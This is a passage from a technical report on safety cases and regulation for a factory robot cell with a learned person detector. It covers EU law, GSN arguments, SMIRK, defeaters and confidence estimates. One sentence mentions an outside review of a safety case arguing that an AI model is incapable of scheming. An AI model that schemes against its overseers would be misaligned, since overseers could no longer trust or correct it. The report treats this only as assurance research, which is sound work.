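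An employer might install a retrained detector that the integrator had not planned for. If it misses more people and the cell now needs a laser scanner connected to its safety controls, the employer has probably made a substantial modification. The update would not count as one if the integrator had planned for retraining. Foreseeable software updates belong in the original risk assessment, so the integrator has good reason to describe there how the parties will approve new versions.

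### The move out of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for high-risk systems, covering risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Machinery was originally in Section A of the Act's product list, which meant these requirements would apply to it directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to Section B. A safety component in a machine can still be classified as high-risk, but these requirements no longer apply to it directly.

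The Commission must instead write matching requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules it adopts under powers the legislators give it. The amending text, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, also lists the AI Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

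The new requirements will cover AI systems that count as high-risk because they are safety components or are themselves products under the Machinery Regulation. Under the AI Act, this classification also depends on whether the product must undergo third-party assessment. The dispute over frozen models may therefore affect which detectors the requirements cover, as well as who assesses those detectors.

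In November 2026, IBF Solutions still described the delegated acts and a request for new standards on AI in machinery as planned.

### What manufacturers can rely on until 2028

For about 18 months after January 2027, the Machinery Regulation may apply without the detailed AI requirements. Its general requirements still apply during that period, so a manufacturer cannot use a detector that leaves workers exposed, even while the AI rules are unfinished.

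During this period, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that complies with them is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for such systems. The presumption has limited value at first, because the Commission has not yet added most of those requirements.

IBF Solutions reports that the first AI Act standard, EN 18286:2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. It covers quality management by providers of AI systems. A well-organised supplier is more likely to find and correct faults, but following the standard does not show that a detector misses people rarely enough to be relied on to trigger a protective stop.

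The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to limit their liability by also taking account of the state of science and technology. The integrator of the gearbox cell should therefore be able to explain why the detector's tests were adequate when judged against current research, rather than only cite guidance such as ISO/IEC TR 5469.

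Cybersecurity has a tighter schedule. The Commission received requests in many position papers to delay the Regulation's new rules on protection against corruption, which cover tampering with software and data. In April 2026, it did not expect a delay. The supporting standard, EN 50742, was due in October 2026, only three months before manufacturers must comply.

### Arguments over the change

The argument for the change is that applying two laws to one machine creates unnecessary work, though industry has an obvious interest in the change. The legislators accepted that the laws might overlap and chose a simpler framework specific to machinery. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments for an AI component and the complete machine.

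The saving may be smaller than this suggests, because Recital 37 of Regulation 2026/1744 describes the AI Act as complementing product laws without duplicating them, and the Act already let companies combine their risk and quality management for both. Manufacturers will probably benefit most from a single set of requirements and standards, provided the Commission finishes them on time.

Workers' safety organisations have been more cautious. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the proposal to move machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. EUROGIP accepts that the legislators wanted to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but warns that actual protection will depend on the delegated acts.

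Another concern, which Mahler points out, is that the Machinery Regulation focuses on health and safety, while the AI Act also considers human rights. A detector that misses workers in wheelchairs is a safety problem under either law. Using the same cameras to rank workers by speed is not a machinery hazard, but it may still be high-risk under a separate part of the AI Act, which the move did not affect. Data protection law also still applies.

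### The United States and Japan

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's notified-body assessment for industrial robots. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218:2025, is a voluntary standard. The legal duties fall mainly on the employer. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, employers must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and a general rule requires them to guard dangerous machines.

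The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces these duties, has no separate standard for robots. Its inspectors can use R15.06 as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard. An American employer could therefore start using a frozen detector without outside approval, but would have to defend that decision after an accident or an inspection. Customers and insurers may still ask for certificates.

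Japan also regulates mainly through the employer. Its workplace safety rules require a fence or equivalent protection wherever contact with an operating industrial robot could endanger workers. In 2013, the labour ministry clarified that people may work beside a robot without a fence if a risk assessment shows the danger has been removed. Employers can also rely on documented compliance with the 2011 edition of ISO 10218. These rules do not distinguish between learned and conventional detectors, so the employer would have to show the protection is adequate in either case.

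So the same gearbox cell could need assessment by a notified body in Germany but not in Ohio or Osaka. A manufacturer that sells in all three markets may still prefer to prepare the European evidence once and use it everywhere.

### Certified safety function or assistance?

Altendorf, a German maker of panel saws, sells a learned detector called Hand Guard as a safety assistance system. It uses cameras above the saw to detect hands, and the blade drops below the table if a hand comes too close. The saw keeps its ordinary guard. If the detector misses a hand, a user who works as carefully as before is no worse off than on a saw without it.

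Regulation 2026/1744 excludes AI from the AI Act's definition of a safety component when it serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or performance. But AI does count as a safety component, even if it is called "assistance", when its failure would endanger people or when it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to them. A detector sold to prevent hand injuries seems to meet the second condition.

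Many hand-fed circular saws for wood are themselves listed in Part B of Annex I, so a notified body may have certified a saw for reasons unrelated to AI. A certificate for the saw, or for the mechanism that lowers the blade, does not show that anyone assessed the hand recognition. To show that, it would have to cover the recognition software as part of a safety function and state the performance level and the conditions of use.

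A camera can be certified without containing a learned detector. SICK's safeVisionary2, for example, is a safety-rated 3D camera that measures distances and reports objects in a protective field without needing to recognise them as people. Learned detectors for robot cells are less mature, and those from Neuromeka and Fraunhofer IKS are still prototypes.

In the gearbox cell, the learned detector is merely a production aid as long as the risk assessment does not rely on it. If the integrator used the slower approach speed to justify a smaller scanner field, the detector would perform a safety function, even if its supplier sold it as assistance.

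## How are conventional and learned parts joined in one safety case?

A scanner certificate, a detector test report and a declaration of conformity each cover one part of the gearbox cell or one legal duty. The safety case has to connect them in a single argument that the worker is safe. Mistakes are easiest to overlook where a calculation about one part relies on figures from another.

### Goal Structuring Notation

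Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). (SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British organisation.) The notation has six main elements:

| Element | Symbol | Meaning | Example from the gearbox cell |
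|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The arm stops before a worker can reach it |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a claim to the claims below it | Argue separately about detection, reaction and braking |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Measured stopping distances |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information needed to interpret a claim | The floor plan and the list of tasks |
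| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement deliberately left without support | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for choosing a claim or strategy | ISO 10218-2 prescribes this distance formula |

Solid arrows lead from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow arrows lead to its context, assumptions and justifications. Anyone who draws several claims below another is asserting that all of them are needed and that together they are enough to establish it. No claim may support itself, even indirectly. A hollow diamond marks a claim that nobody has supported yet.

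The working group stresses that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. An integrator could attach the stopping tests to a claim about missed detections without breaking any rule of the notation.

### A safety case for the gearbox cell

Suppose the scanner triggers the protective stop at 1.16 m, and the learned detector slows the arm from 1.0 to 0.25 m/s before the worker gets that close. Besides making abrupt stops rarer, the slowdown gives some protection if the scanner fails, because an arm at a quarter of the speed has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy. A compact safety case could look like this:

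- G1: The risk that the arm injures a worker is acceptably low.
  - G2: The scanner's stop and the force limits protect the worker even if both learned components fail.
    - G2.1: The arm is at rest before a worker who enters the scanner's field can reach it. Evidence: the distance calculation, stopping tests and the scanner's certificate for level d.
    - G2.2: When the arm moves slowly to free a trapped hand, the contact stays within the force limits. Evidence: contact measurements with the sharpest gear.
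  - G3: In at least 999 of 1,000 entries, the arm has slowed to 0.25 m/s before the worker reaches the scanner's field.
    - G3.1: The detector reports the worker within 0.25 s and to within 0.15 m, and misses no more than one entry in 1,000. Evidence: timing and position tests, and 3,000 entries without a miss.
    - G3.2: The monitor slows the arm if a report is late, the image is outside the tested range or the camera has moved. Evidence: tests with deliberate faults.
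  - G4: The learned components cannot weaken the conventional protection.
    - G4.1: The motion policy cannot drive the arm faster than 1.0 m/s. Evidence: tests of a conventional speed monitor.
    - G4.2: The detector can lower the speed limit but cannot raise it, cancel a stop or restart the arm. Evidence: a review of the connections and tests with false detector outputs.
    - G4.3: A protective stop does not make the arm drop a gear. No evidence yet.

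G4.3 would carry the hollow diamond, because nobody has yet shown that braking won't shake a badly gripped gear loose. The integrator could close the gap with a conventional sensor that checks the grip before each lift, plus braking tests with every type of gear. Until then, the case for G1 is incomplete, however reliable the scanner is.

The whole tree also assumes that the risk assessment found the important hazards, and the diagram should show this assumption next to G1.

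### What each part has to guarantee

The slowdown has to begin well outside the scanner's field. During the detector's 0.25 s reaction time, the worker and the arm come 0.65 m closer. Slowing the arm to 0.25 m/s takes another 0.225 s at its normal braking rate, which uses up 0.50 m. With a position error of 0.15 m, the distance is

$$1.16 + 0.65 + 0.50 + 0.15 = 2.46\ \text{m}$$

The integrator might round this up to 2.5 m. That number depends on guarantees from several parties, as does the scanner's 1.16 m:

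| Guarantee | Who gives it | What relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops within 0.30 s and 0.15 m with the heaviest gear | Robot maker, confirmed by the integrator | The scanner's 1.16 m |
| The arm never exceeds 1.0 m/s | Integrator, using a conventional speed monitor | Both distances |
| Reports arrive within 0.25 s, with a position error below 0.15 m | Model supplier, confirmed on the cell's own computer | The slowdown at 2.5 m |
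| The detector misses no more than one entry in 1,000 | Model supplier, confirmed by a trial in the cell | The success rate in G3 |
| The scanner detects the entries in that trial | Scanner maker | The measured miss rate |
| Light, clothing and layout stay within the tested range | Employer | Every figure for the detector |

The scanner's 1.16 m does not depend on any figure for the detector, so G2 can hold even if the learned components fail. However, the detector's measured miss rate depends on the scanner, which is the reference for that measurement.

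Both sides of a joint must also use the same definition for each number. A supplier might promise one missed image in 1,000, while G3 allows one missed entry in 1,000. The supplier might also time the detector from when the image arrives to when it gives an output, which leaves out camera exposure and image transfer, even though the worker keeps walking during both.

One party can rarely write the whole case, because the supplier knows the detector and the integrator knows the cell. GSN therefore allows separate modules, joined by contracts. According to SCSC, a claim can be marked as needing support from such a contract. For the gearbox cell, the contract would contain the rows of this table.

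### How a broken assumption travels upwards

Suppose an update to the detector's software raises the longest delay from 0.25 s to 0.40 s. The same update also changes the time stamp, which now records when the report leaves the detector instead of when the camera took the image. The monitor checks the age of each report and should detect the longer delay, but it raises no alarm because the new time stamp makes every report look new.

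G3.1 and G3.2 are now false. In the worst case, the arm is still moving at 0.80 m/s when the worker reaches the scanner's field, so G3, which covers the extra protection, fails too. G1 needs all three branches, so it has lost part of its support. G2, which covers the main protection, still holds because the 1.16 m was calculated for an arm at full speed.

A seemingly harmless change would make the same fault much more serious. The arm normally reaches the scanner's field at only 0.25 m/s, and at that speed the distance formula gives 0.59 m instead of 1.16 m. If the firm shrank the field to match, the worker could stand closer without stopping the arm, but G2 would then rely on G3. If the detector missed the worker, the arm would arrive at full speed with about half the distance it needs to stop. At the miss rate in G3.1, this would happen about every 50 hours.

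The scanner and the detector could still pass their separate tests after this change. A reviewer who reads G2 should notice the problem, though, because the stop no longer protects the worker "even if both learned components fail". Such wording is useful because it states a condition that someone can check after every change.

### Few examples from machinery

Integrators have few existing safety cases to copy. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, found that safety cases are rare in machinery manufacturing. ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 do not address them, and neither do ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its planned successor. Wolny and colleagues also reviewed the literature and found no detailed safety case for AI in machinery. The German research project ExamAI had already recommended such cases in Adler and Kläs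 (2022), *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*.

Wolny and colleagues point out that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act explains why a machine that meets its requirements is safe. Adler (2022) argues that regulators should concentrate on the claims near the top of a safety case, because a detailed requirement may be irrelevant to a particular valid argument. A minimum number of training images, for instance, would contribute nothing to G2. This approach leaves more work to the notified body, which has to judge each argument on its merits.

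The closest work since then seems to be on the Fraunhofer person detector. Kurzidem and colleagues start from the requirement that a forceful collision between the arm and a person must be improbable. They divide it into physical and software goals, one of which is a "sufficiently low" miss rate for the detector. Their paper gives the collision requirement, the miss-rate goal and the test results, but not all the reasoning that connects them. They say that deriving requirements for a learned model from those for the whole application is still difficult. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* describes a demonstration of the detector as an assistance system alongside light barriers, and a safety case for that arrangement would probably resemble the one above.

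*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a cell in use whose safety measures include speed limits, marked zones, a check that flags low-confidence predictions before they become robot commands, and an emergency stop on a separate safety-rated circuit. These could all be evidence in a safety case. The case would also need to state how the measures depend on each other, such as how far the arm can travel after a confident but wrong prediction before the emergency stop halts it. Rashid's machine-checked monitor could support a claim about the stop's decision logic, with the distance thresholds stated as an assumption.

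Wolny and colleagues propose building a public reference example for autonomous machinery. Anyone could challenge a step in its argument, and the community would record the objections, the replies and alternative ways to structure the same evidence.

### SMIRK, a complete case from another sector

Car researchers have already published a complete safety case for a learned component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports on a Swedish project that built an emergency braking system in a simulator and released its software, data and safety argument. A radar first finds an object in front of the car. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a learned detector classifies the object as a pedestrian or not. A second network, the monitor, rejects images unlike the training data, and a few simple rules check that the result is physically plausible. The car brakes only if the detection passes all the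 checks.

The operating conditions are limited to a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements under these conditions. The argument then addresses two hazards separately. The car might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else. The researchers considered the second hazard especially hard for a driver to counteract.

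The monitor exists mainly to prevent needless braking. Independent testers measured its effect on pedestrians and shapes that the developers had not used in training:

| Result | Limit | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |

Only the combination meets both limits. But the monitor also made the system miss pedestrians about 18 times as often at close range. The test images contained three people, and nearly all of the additional misses involved one of them:

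| Person in the test images | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Man in construction clothing | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman in business clothing | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Most of the misses of the child occurred at more than 80 m, outside the operating conditions, but the additional misses of the construction worker all occurred within 50 m. Since each person appeared in about a third of the images, the system missed him in roughly 8% of the images at that range, which is above the 7% limit. The paper checks the limits separately for the child but not for him. The monitor probably treated his work clothes as an anomaly because it was trained on people in casual and business clothing, which would make such a monitor a poor choice for a factory.

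SMIRK's response to an alarm would be dangerous in the gearbox cell. When the monitor rejects an image, the car ignores that object from then on and leaves the driver to decide whether to brake. In the cell, no driver can take over, so an alarm has to slow or stop the arm. The researchers switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 m because it could not reliably distinguish people from cylinders at that range. The gearbox cell is smaller than that, so its monitor would need far more close-up images.

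The system tests show why a safety case needs claims about distance as well as detection. In 25 pedestrian scenarios, the car began to brake as soon as the radar raised the alarm, but it still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these two, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and had barely slowed when it hit them. This run counted as a success because the test only required the car to start braking. For the gearbox cell, G2.1 avoids this problem by requiring the arm to be at rest before the worker can reach it.

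SMIRK's argument covers roughly what G3 covers in the gearbox cell. It assumes that the learned component's requirements are correct and leaves their justification to the safety work on the whole system. A robot integrator who copied its structure would still have to write G2 and G4.

### When every claim says "sufficient"

The SMIRK argument follows AMLAS. AMLAS-style arguments break a claim of sufficient safety down, over several steps, into claims such as that the training data are sufficient and that the model is sufficiently correct. Kläs and colleagues objected in 2021 that these claims depend on each other, so a reviewer cannot judge them one at a time. Wolny and colleagues repeat the objection, but Adler is an author of both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first.

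Suppose the gearbox detector's training data include 200 images of crouching workers. Whether 200 is sufficient depends on how well the trained detector finds crouching workers. The claim about the data therefore depends on the claim about the model that it is meant to support. GSN forbids loops, but no arrow shows this one because it comes from the meaning of "sufficient".

Developers can answer part of the objection with specific data requirements. For example, SMIRK's data must include images of people at every distance from 10 to 100 m, and a reviewer can check that without running the detector. Such a check shows that the developers followed their plan, but not that the plan leads to an acceptable miss rate. Claims about test data are less open to the objection, because a reviewer can ask whether the test resembles production before anyone sees the result.

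Kläs and colleagues propose splitting the safety argument near the top into two claims, each based on a different criterion for acceptable risk. The first is that the system meets a numerical target with a stated level of confidence. The second is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that further improvements would cost too much for the safety they bring. Neither claim is enough alone. Their example is a traffic-sign detector that misreads one stop sign in 200, which might be the best developers can achieve and still be far too dangerous for a self-driving car.

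Final tests on unused data support the numerical target. The choice of training data, the design of the network and the tests during development support the claim about reasonable effort. The specification and the measures during operation support both. A well-documented training process therefore cannot make up for a failed final test. To show reasonable effort, developers add images of crouching workers until the miss rate no longer falls noticeably. They don't need to prove that 200 images were sufficient.

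For the gearbox cell as a whole, the numerical target is fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, which rests on G2 and G4. The slowdown in G3 belongs to the claim about reasonable effort. The two structures lead to different conclusions when something changes:

| Event | One chain of "sufficient" claims | Two separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's delay rises to 0.40 s | G1 loses support, and the diagram does not show how serious this is | The target still holds, but the claim about reasonable effort fails until someone fixes the delay |
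| The supplier will not describe its training data | The claim about sufficient data fails, even if the detector performs well | The integrator's own tests still support the detector's miss rate, but the claim about reasonable effort has a gap |
| The firm wants to remove the scanner | Reviewers may disagree about whether the detector is "sufficient" | The target allows one miss in 20 million entries, while the evidence supports one in 1,000 |

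The separate criteria work better in all three cases, mainly because they require somebody to write down a numerical target, though they don't make that target easier to reach.

Kläs and colleagues acknowledge that critics could attack the claim about reasonable effort because nobody yet knows enough about which measures work best for learned components. An employer and a workers' representative may also disagree about what is too expensive. Counting the slowdown as protection may make the detector a safety component under the AI Act.

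An integrator can use the two criteria at the top of the safety case and AMLAS to produce the evidence below them. This would have exposed a missing step in SMIRK, where neither the 93% accuracy requirement nor the 7% limit on missed pedestrians comes from a decision about how many accidents are acceptable. The researchers took the 93% figure from an example in AMLAS and checked that it worked in their simulator, and earlier research inspired the 7% limit.

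## What evidence would show that the combined safety case is adequate?

A safety case with a sensible structure and a clear numerical target can still be wrong, because its conclusion may not follow from its claims or its evidence may be too weak to support them. Robot cells with carefully argued safety cases might also injure as many people as cells without them. Reviewers can examine the argument and evidence for the gearbox cell before production starts, but only records from many cells could show whether safety cases prevent injuries.

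### Looking for defeaters

Reviewers test an argument by looking for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine one of its steps. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. For example, claim G2.1 is that the arm is at rest before a worker can reach it. A test in which someone reached the moving arm would rebut this claim. Finding that the testers had used a lighter gear than the heaviest one in production would undercut it, because the arm might still stop in time with the heaviest gear, but the tests would not show that it does.

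Bloomfield and Rushby made this search central to their Assurance 2.0 method. Reviewers first check whether each claim must be true if the claims below it are. They then challenge the argument with defeaters, and only then consider numbers. Developers must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. The original manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), also calls for developers to record the defeaters they have answered. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby set the goal of "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict.

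The method also attaches a side claim to a step that states when the step is sound. In the gearbox cell, a trial may show that the detector misses fewer than one entry in 1,000. Concluding that it will do as well in production requires the side claim that the trial resembled production. Many of the best defeaters will probably be reasons to doubt that claim.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a template for recording defeaters. A shortened card for the gearbox cell might look like this:

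| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected claim | G3.1: the detector misses no more than one entry in 1,000 |
| Defeater | The scanner and the detector may miss the same worker, and the trial would not count that miss |
| When it arises | Oil mist on both lenses, or crates that block both views |
| How to detect it | Review a random sample of video from a separate camera |
| Remaining risk | Joint misses may be too rare to appear in the sample |

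Nobody can prove that a list of defeaters is complete. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts known examples into seven categories, which reviewers could use as a checklist. However, the examples come from only six safety arguments, because many published cases mention no defeaters.

### Putting numbers on confidence

Suppose the stopping tests make the integrator 95% confident that the arm brakes within 0.15 m with every gear, and a separate calculation from the robot maker's data makes the integrator 90% confident of the same thing. The doubts are 5% and 10%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, multiply such doubts if the two kinds of evidence are independent:

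$$0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$$

This gives 99.5% confidence. If the integrator is only 90% sure that the tests and the calculation are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the two figures and get about 89.5%.

That result is strange because the tests alone gave 95%, and confidence should not fall below that even if the calculation added nothing. If the 10% doubt concerns only independence, a fairer estimate gives 99.5% a weight of 0.9 and 95% a weight of 0.1, which comes to about 99%. The remaining doubt is 10.5% or about 1%, depending on how the integrator treats the single judgement about independence.

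Subjective logic describes confidence with three numbers that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If the detector has found every crouching worker in a handful of tests, the integrator might assign 0.6 to belief and 0.4 to uncertainty. If it had instead failed 40% of many tests, the 0.4 would go to disbelief. A single probability of 0.6 would not distinguish too little evidence from bad evidence.

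Researchers now want to update such figures during operation. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes one way to do this. *CUBICS* (2026) combines subjective logic with Bayesian statistics and keeps a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. In the gearbox cell, this could prevent good day-shift results from masking poor night-shift results.

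The most thorough criticism of these calculations is NASA's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), which examined 12 techniques and found examples with implausible results for nine of them. In one example, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Other techniques average the claims, so one very weak claim among 20 hardly affects the result. Most proposals included a plausible-looking example but no experiment or historical study.

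Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers using their method would reject an argument with such a weak claim before calculating anything. They consider subjective logic a poor fit for Assurance 2.0 because it is meant to assess an argument's soundness and strength at the same time. Their defence is reasonable, but it depends on reviewers noticing the weak claim.

Both numerical and verbal estimates of likelihood have contributed to harm. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently.

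For the gearbox cell, these calculations seem useful for deciding which claim needs more evidence, but not for deciding whether to approve the cell. Someone would still have to choose a pass mark, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves that choice to practitioners.

### Do reviewers find the flaws?

The best evidence would come from planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many the reviewers find. The closest existing evidence comes from flaws already present in real safety cases. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues report in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that two of them separately read three such cases. In a case for flying aircraft closer together, one reviewer marked 15 flaws and the other 18. They found 29 different flaws between them, so at most four appeared on both lists.

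Part of the gap arose because the argument repeated one kind of faulty inference many times, and one reviewer stopped marking it after the first few. But even without flaws of that type, one reviewer found ten and the other three, with none in common. In the second safety case, on storing radioactive waste, one reviewer found two accepted flaws and the other found none. In the third, on managing a whole region's airspace, the reviewers marked ten and eight flaws, with about four in common.

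Greenwell and colleagues did not set out to measure agreement, two reviewers are a very small sample, and nobody knows how many flaws both missed. But the results suggest that one reviewer is not enough, and that a safety case may have many flaws even if a second reviewer finds few.

Reviewers often know less about the system than its developers do, and the documents can be very long. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (*LLMs as Judges*, 2025) mention an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages with nearly 400 supporting documents. They tested four language models as reviewers and found them helpful, but the models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to use. Newer models would probably do better. The study rated how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, but these ratings don't measure what share of the flaws a model finds.

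Developers are also poorly placed to find their own mistakes. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing how hard it is to write a safety case without favouring evidence for the desired conclusion. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists this bias among the main weaknesses of current practice, along with writing the case after the design is finished and treating it as paperwork. He recommends looking for ways the system may be unsafe.

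An outside review can help show whether the safety case is adequate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of a published safety case for an AI model. Two reviewers each took a separate branch of the argument, listed its defeaters and then criticised each other's work. The team found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved defeaters. In the gearbox cell, such a review might have caught the confusion between one missed image in 1,000 and one missed entry in 1,000.

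### Do safety cases prevent injuries?

There is little evidence that safety cases work. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) calls the evidence "poor". It consists mostly of accounts of individual projects and interviews with people who use safety cases. The criticism is more credible because all three work at the University of York, where much of the research on safety cases began. Wolny and colleagues accept that the evidence is weak but note that the same is true of many methods in safety engineering, because good experiments are expensive.

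Safety cases may work even if the evidence for them is weak. Habli and colleagues argue that it is useful to compare them with other ways of spending the same money, such as following detailed standards for each type of machine. An integrator who spends three weeks writing a safety case has that much less time to test the arm.

One recommendation is to study how safety cases might work. Writing the argument may make engineers notice hazards they had overlooked, or it may mostly produce documents that please a customer. Researchers could observe several integrators and count the design changes that result from writing the case. The findings would also bear on whether to automate the writing, because a safety case written by software might not improve anyone's understanding of the cell.

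Comparing injury rates in cells with and without safety cases would take a very large study. Suppose cells without safety cases cause one injury per 1,000 years of operation, and a safety case halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 50,000 years of operation in each group, such as 10,000 cells observed for five years. Even then, the safety cases might not explain the difference, because firms that write them may be more careful in other ways.

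Existing injury records are even less suited to this comparison. They rarely include how many robots were in use and for how long, so nobody can calculate an injury rate from them. A report may identify the robot but omit whether the installation was a collaborative application, contained a learned component or had a safety case. Minor contacts often go unreported. American employers, for example, must notify OSHA of amputations, the loss of an eye and hospital admissions, but not of minor injuries such as bruises.

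The records are more useful for finding hazards. If several reports describe workers trapped while clearing a jam, the integrator can check whether the risk assessment covers that situation. But a clean record for one cell is only weak evidence that the cell is safe. If each cell averaged one injury every 1,000 years, about 99 cells in 100 would go ten years without an injury.

### Confidence from past safe operation

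The gearbox cell's own operation can still provide evidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much confidence a period without accidents justifies. They developed the method for self-driving vehicles but expect it to work best for machines with limited tasks in controlled surroundings, such as a self-moving crane in a factory.

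The calculation starts with a probability $P$ that the design contains no dangerous fault. If there is a fault, nobody knows how often it causes a failure, so the method assumes the least favourable rate. Let $x$ be the probability that a faulty design gets through the past period without a failure. The probability that it also gets through a future period $k$ times as long is then $x^{k+1}$ for the two periods together. After a failure-free past, confidence in a failure-free future is

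$$R = \frac{P + (1-P)\,x^{k+1}}{P + (1-P)\,x}$$

Suppose $P$ is 92% and the future period is five times as long as the past one. The least favourable value of $x$ is about 0.70, which describes a fault rare enough to stay hidden so far but likely to appear later:

$$R = \frac{0.92 + 0.08 \times 0.118}{0.92 + 0.08 \times 0.70} \approx 0.95$$

For the gearbox cell, a failure would mean that the arm is still moving when a worker could reach it. If the cell has run for 60 production days without one, the integrator can be 95% confident of no failure for another 300 days, or about 15 months. The result depends heavily on the starting assumption:

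| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous design fault | Further operation with 95% confidence, after 60 good days |
|---|---|
| 92% | 300 days |
| 82% | 60 days |
| 72% | 30 days |
| 50% | 12 days |
| 7% | 2 days |

Most of the confidence in the first row was there before the 60 days began. Someone who is 92% sure that there is no fault is already at least 92% sure of no failure over any period, so the 60 days added only three percentage points. Spread over 300 days at 16 hours a day, or 4,800 hours, the remaining 5% risk equals about ten failures per million hours, which is ten times the limit for level d.

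The prior confidence has to come from careful design, testing and review, and these can mislead. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where advance assessments were badly wrong.

A figure of 92% may be defensible for the scanner's stop, which is simple and uses conventional parts, but it makes no sense for the learned detector, because G3 already allows the detector to miss one entry in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems with learned components may not qualify for this kind of calculation, because nobody understands them well enough to justify the prior. The integrator should therefore use the calculation for the conventional protection in G2 and measure the detector by counting its misses.

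The calculation also requires the cell and its use to stay the same. Sixty days of operation in summer provide little evidence of how the cell will perform in low winter sun. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later methods that preserve some confidence after a change, but only if there are good reasons to believe that the change was an improvement. One dangerous failure removes the confidence completely, because it proves that the design has a fault.

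If a manufacturer installs identical cells at a steady rate, confidence lasts for fewer years because total operation grows with the square of time. The total reaches six times its current value after $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.45, times the period so far. After one good year, the manufacturer has 95% confidence for about another year and a half, compared with five years if the number of cells were fixed.

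### Staged introduction and early warnings

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes monitoring a system after deployment and relaxing its operating restrictions as experience increases confidence in it. Workers would bear the risk while confidence is lowest, but in the gearbox cell the scanner's stop largely addresses this concern because it does not depend on the detector.

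A supervisor during the first weeks of operation would be too slow to intervene after a missed detection, but can watch for behaviour left out of the risk assessment, such as a worker leaning a trolley against the scanner's post or reaching around the bench to save a few steps.

Bishop and colleagues distinguish lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading ones, such as near misses, which may give earlier warning. Nobody has yet established exactly how leading indicators relate to accidents, so the integrator should define each one by its place in the argument. For example, G3 fails if the arm reaches the scanner's field at more than 0.25 m/s, and G2 fails if the arm is still moving when a worker could touch it, even if nobody gets hurt.

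Needless stops matter too, because they tempt people to shrink the scanner's field or block the sensor. A sudden fall in their number can also be a bad sign, since someone may have changed the settings rather than removed the trolleys.

### A test programme for the gearbox cell

Before the detector has any influence on the arm, the integrator could collect this evidence:

| Evidence | Result needed |
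|---|---|
| Two outside reviewers work separately on a copy of the safety case with ten planted flaws | Together they find at least nine, and the integrator answers every real defeater they raise |
| Stopping tests with every gear, at the highest speed and longest reach | No stop takes more than 0.30 s or 0.15 m |
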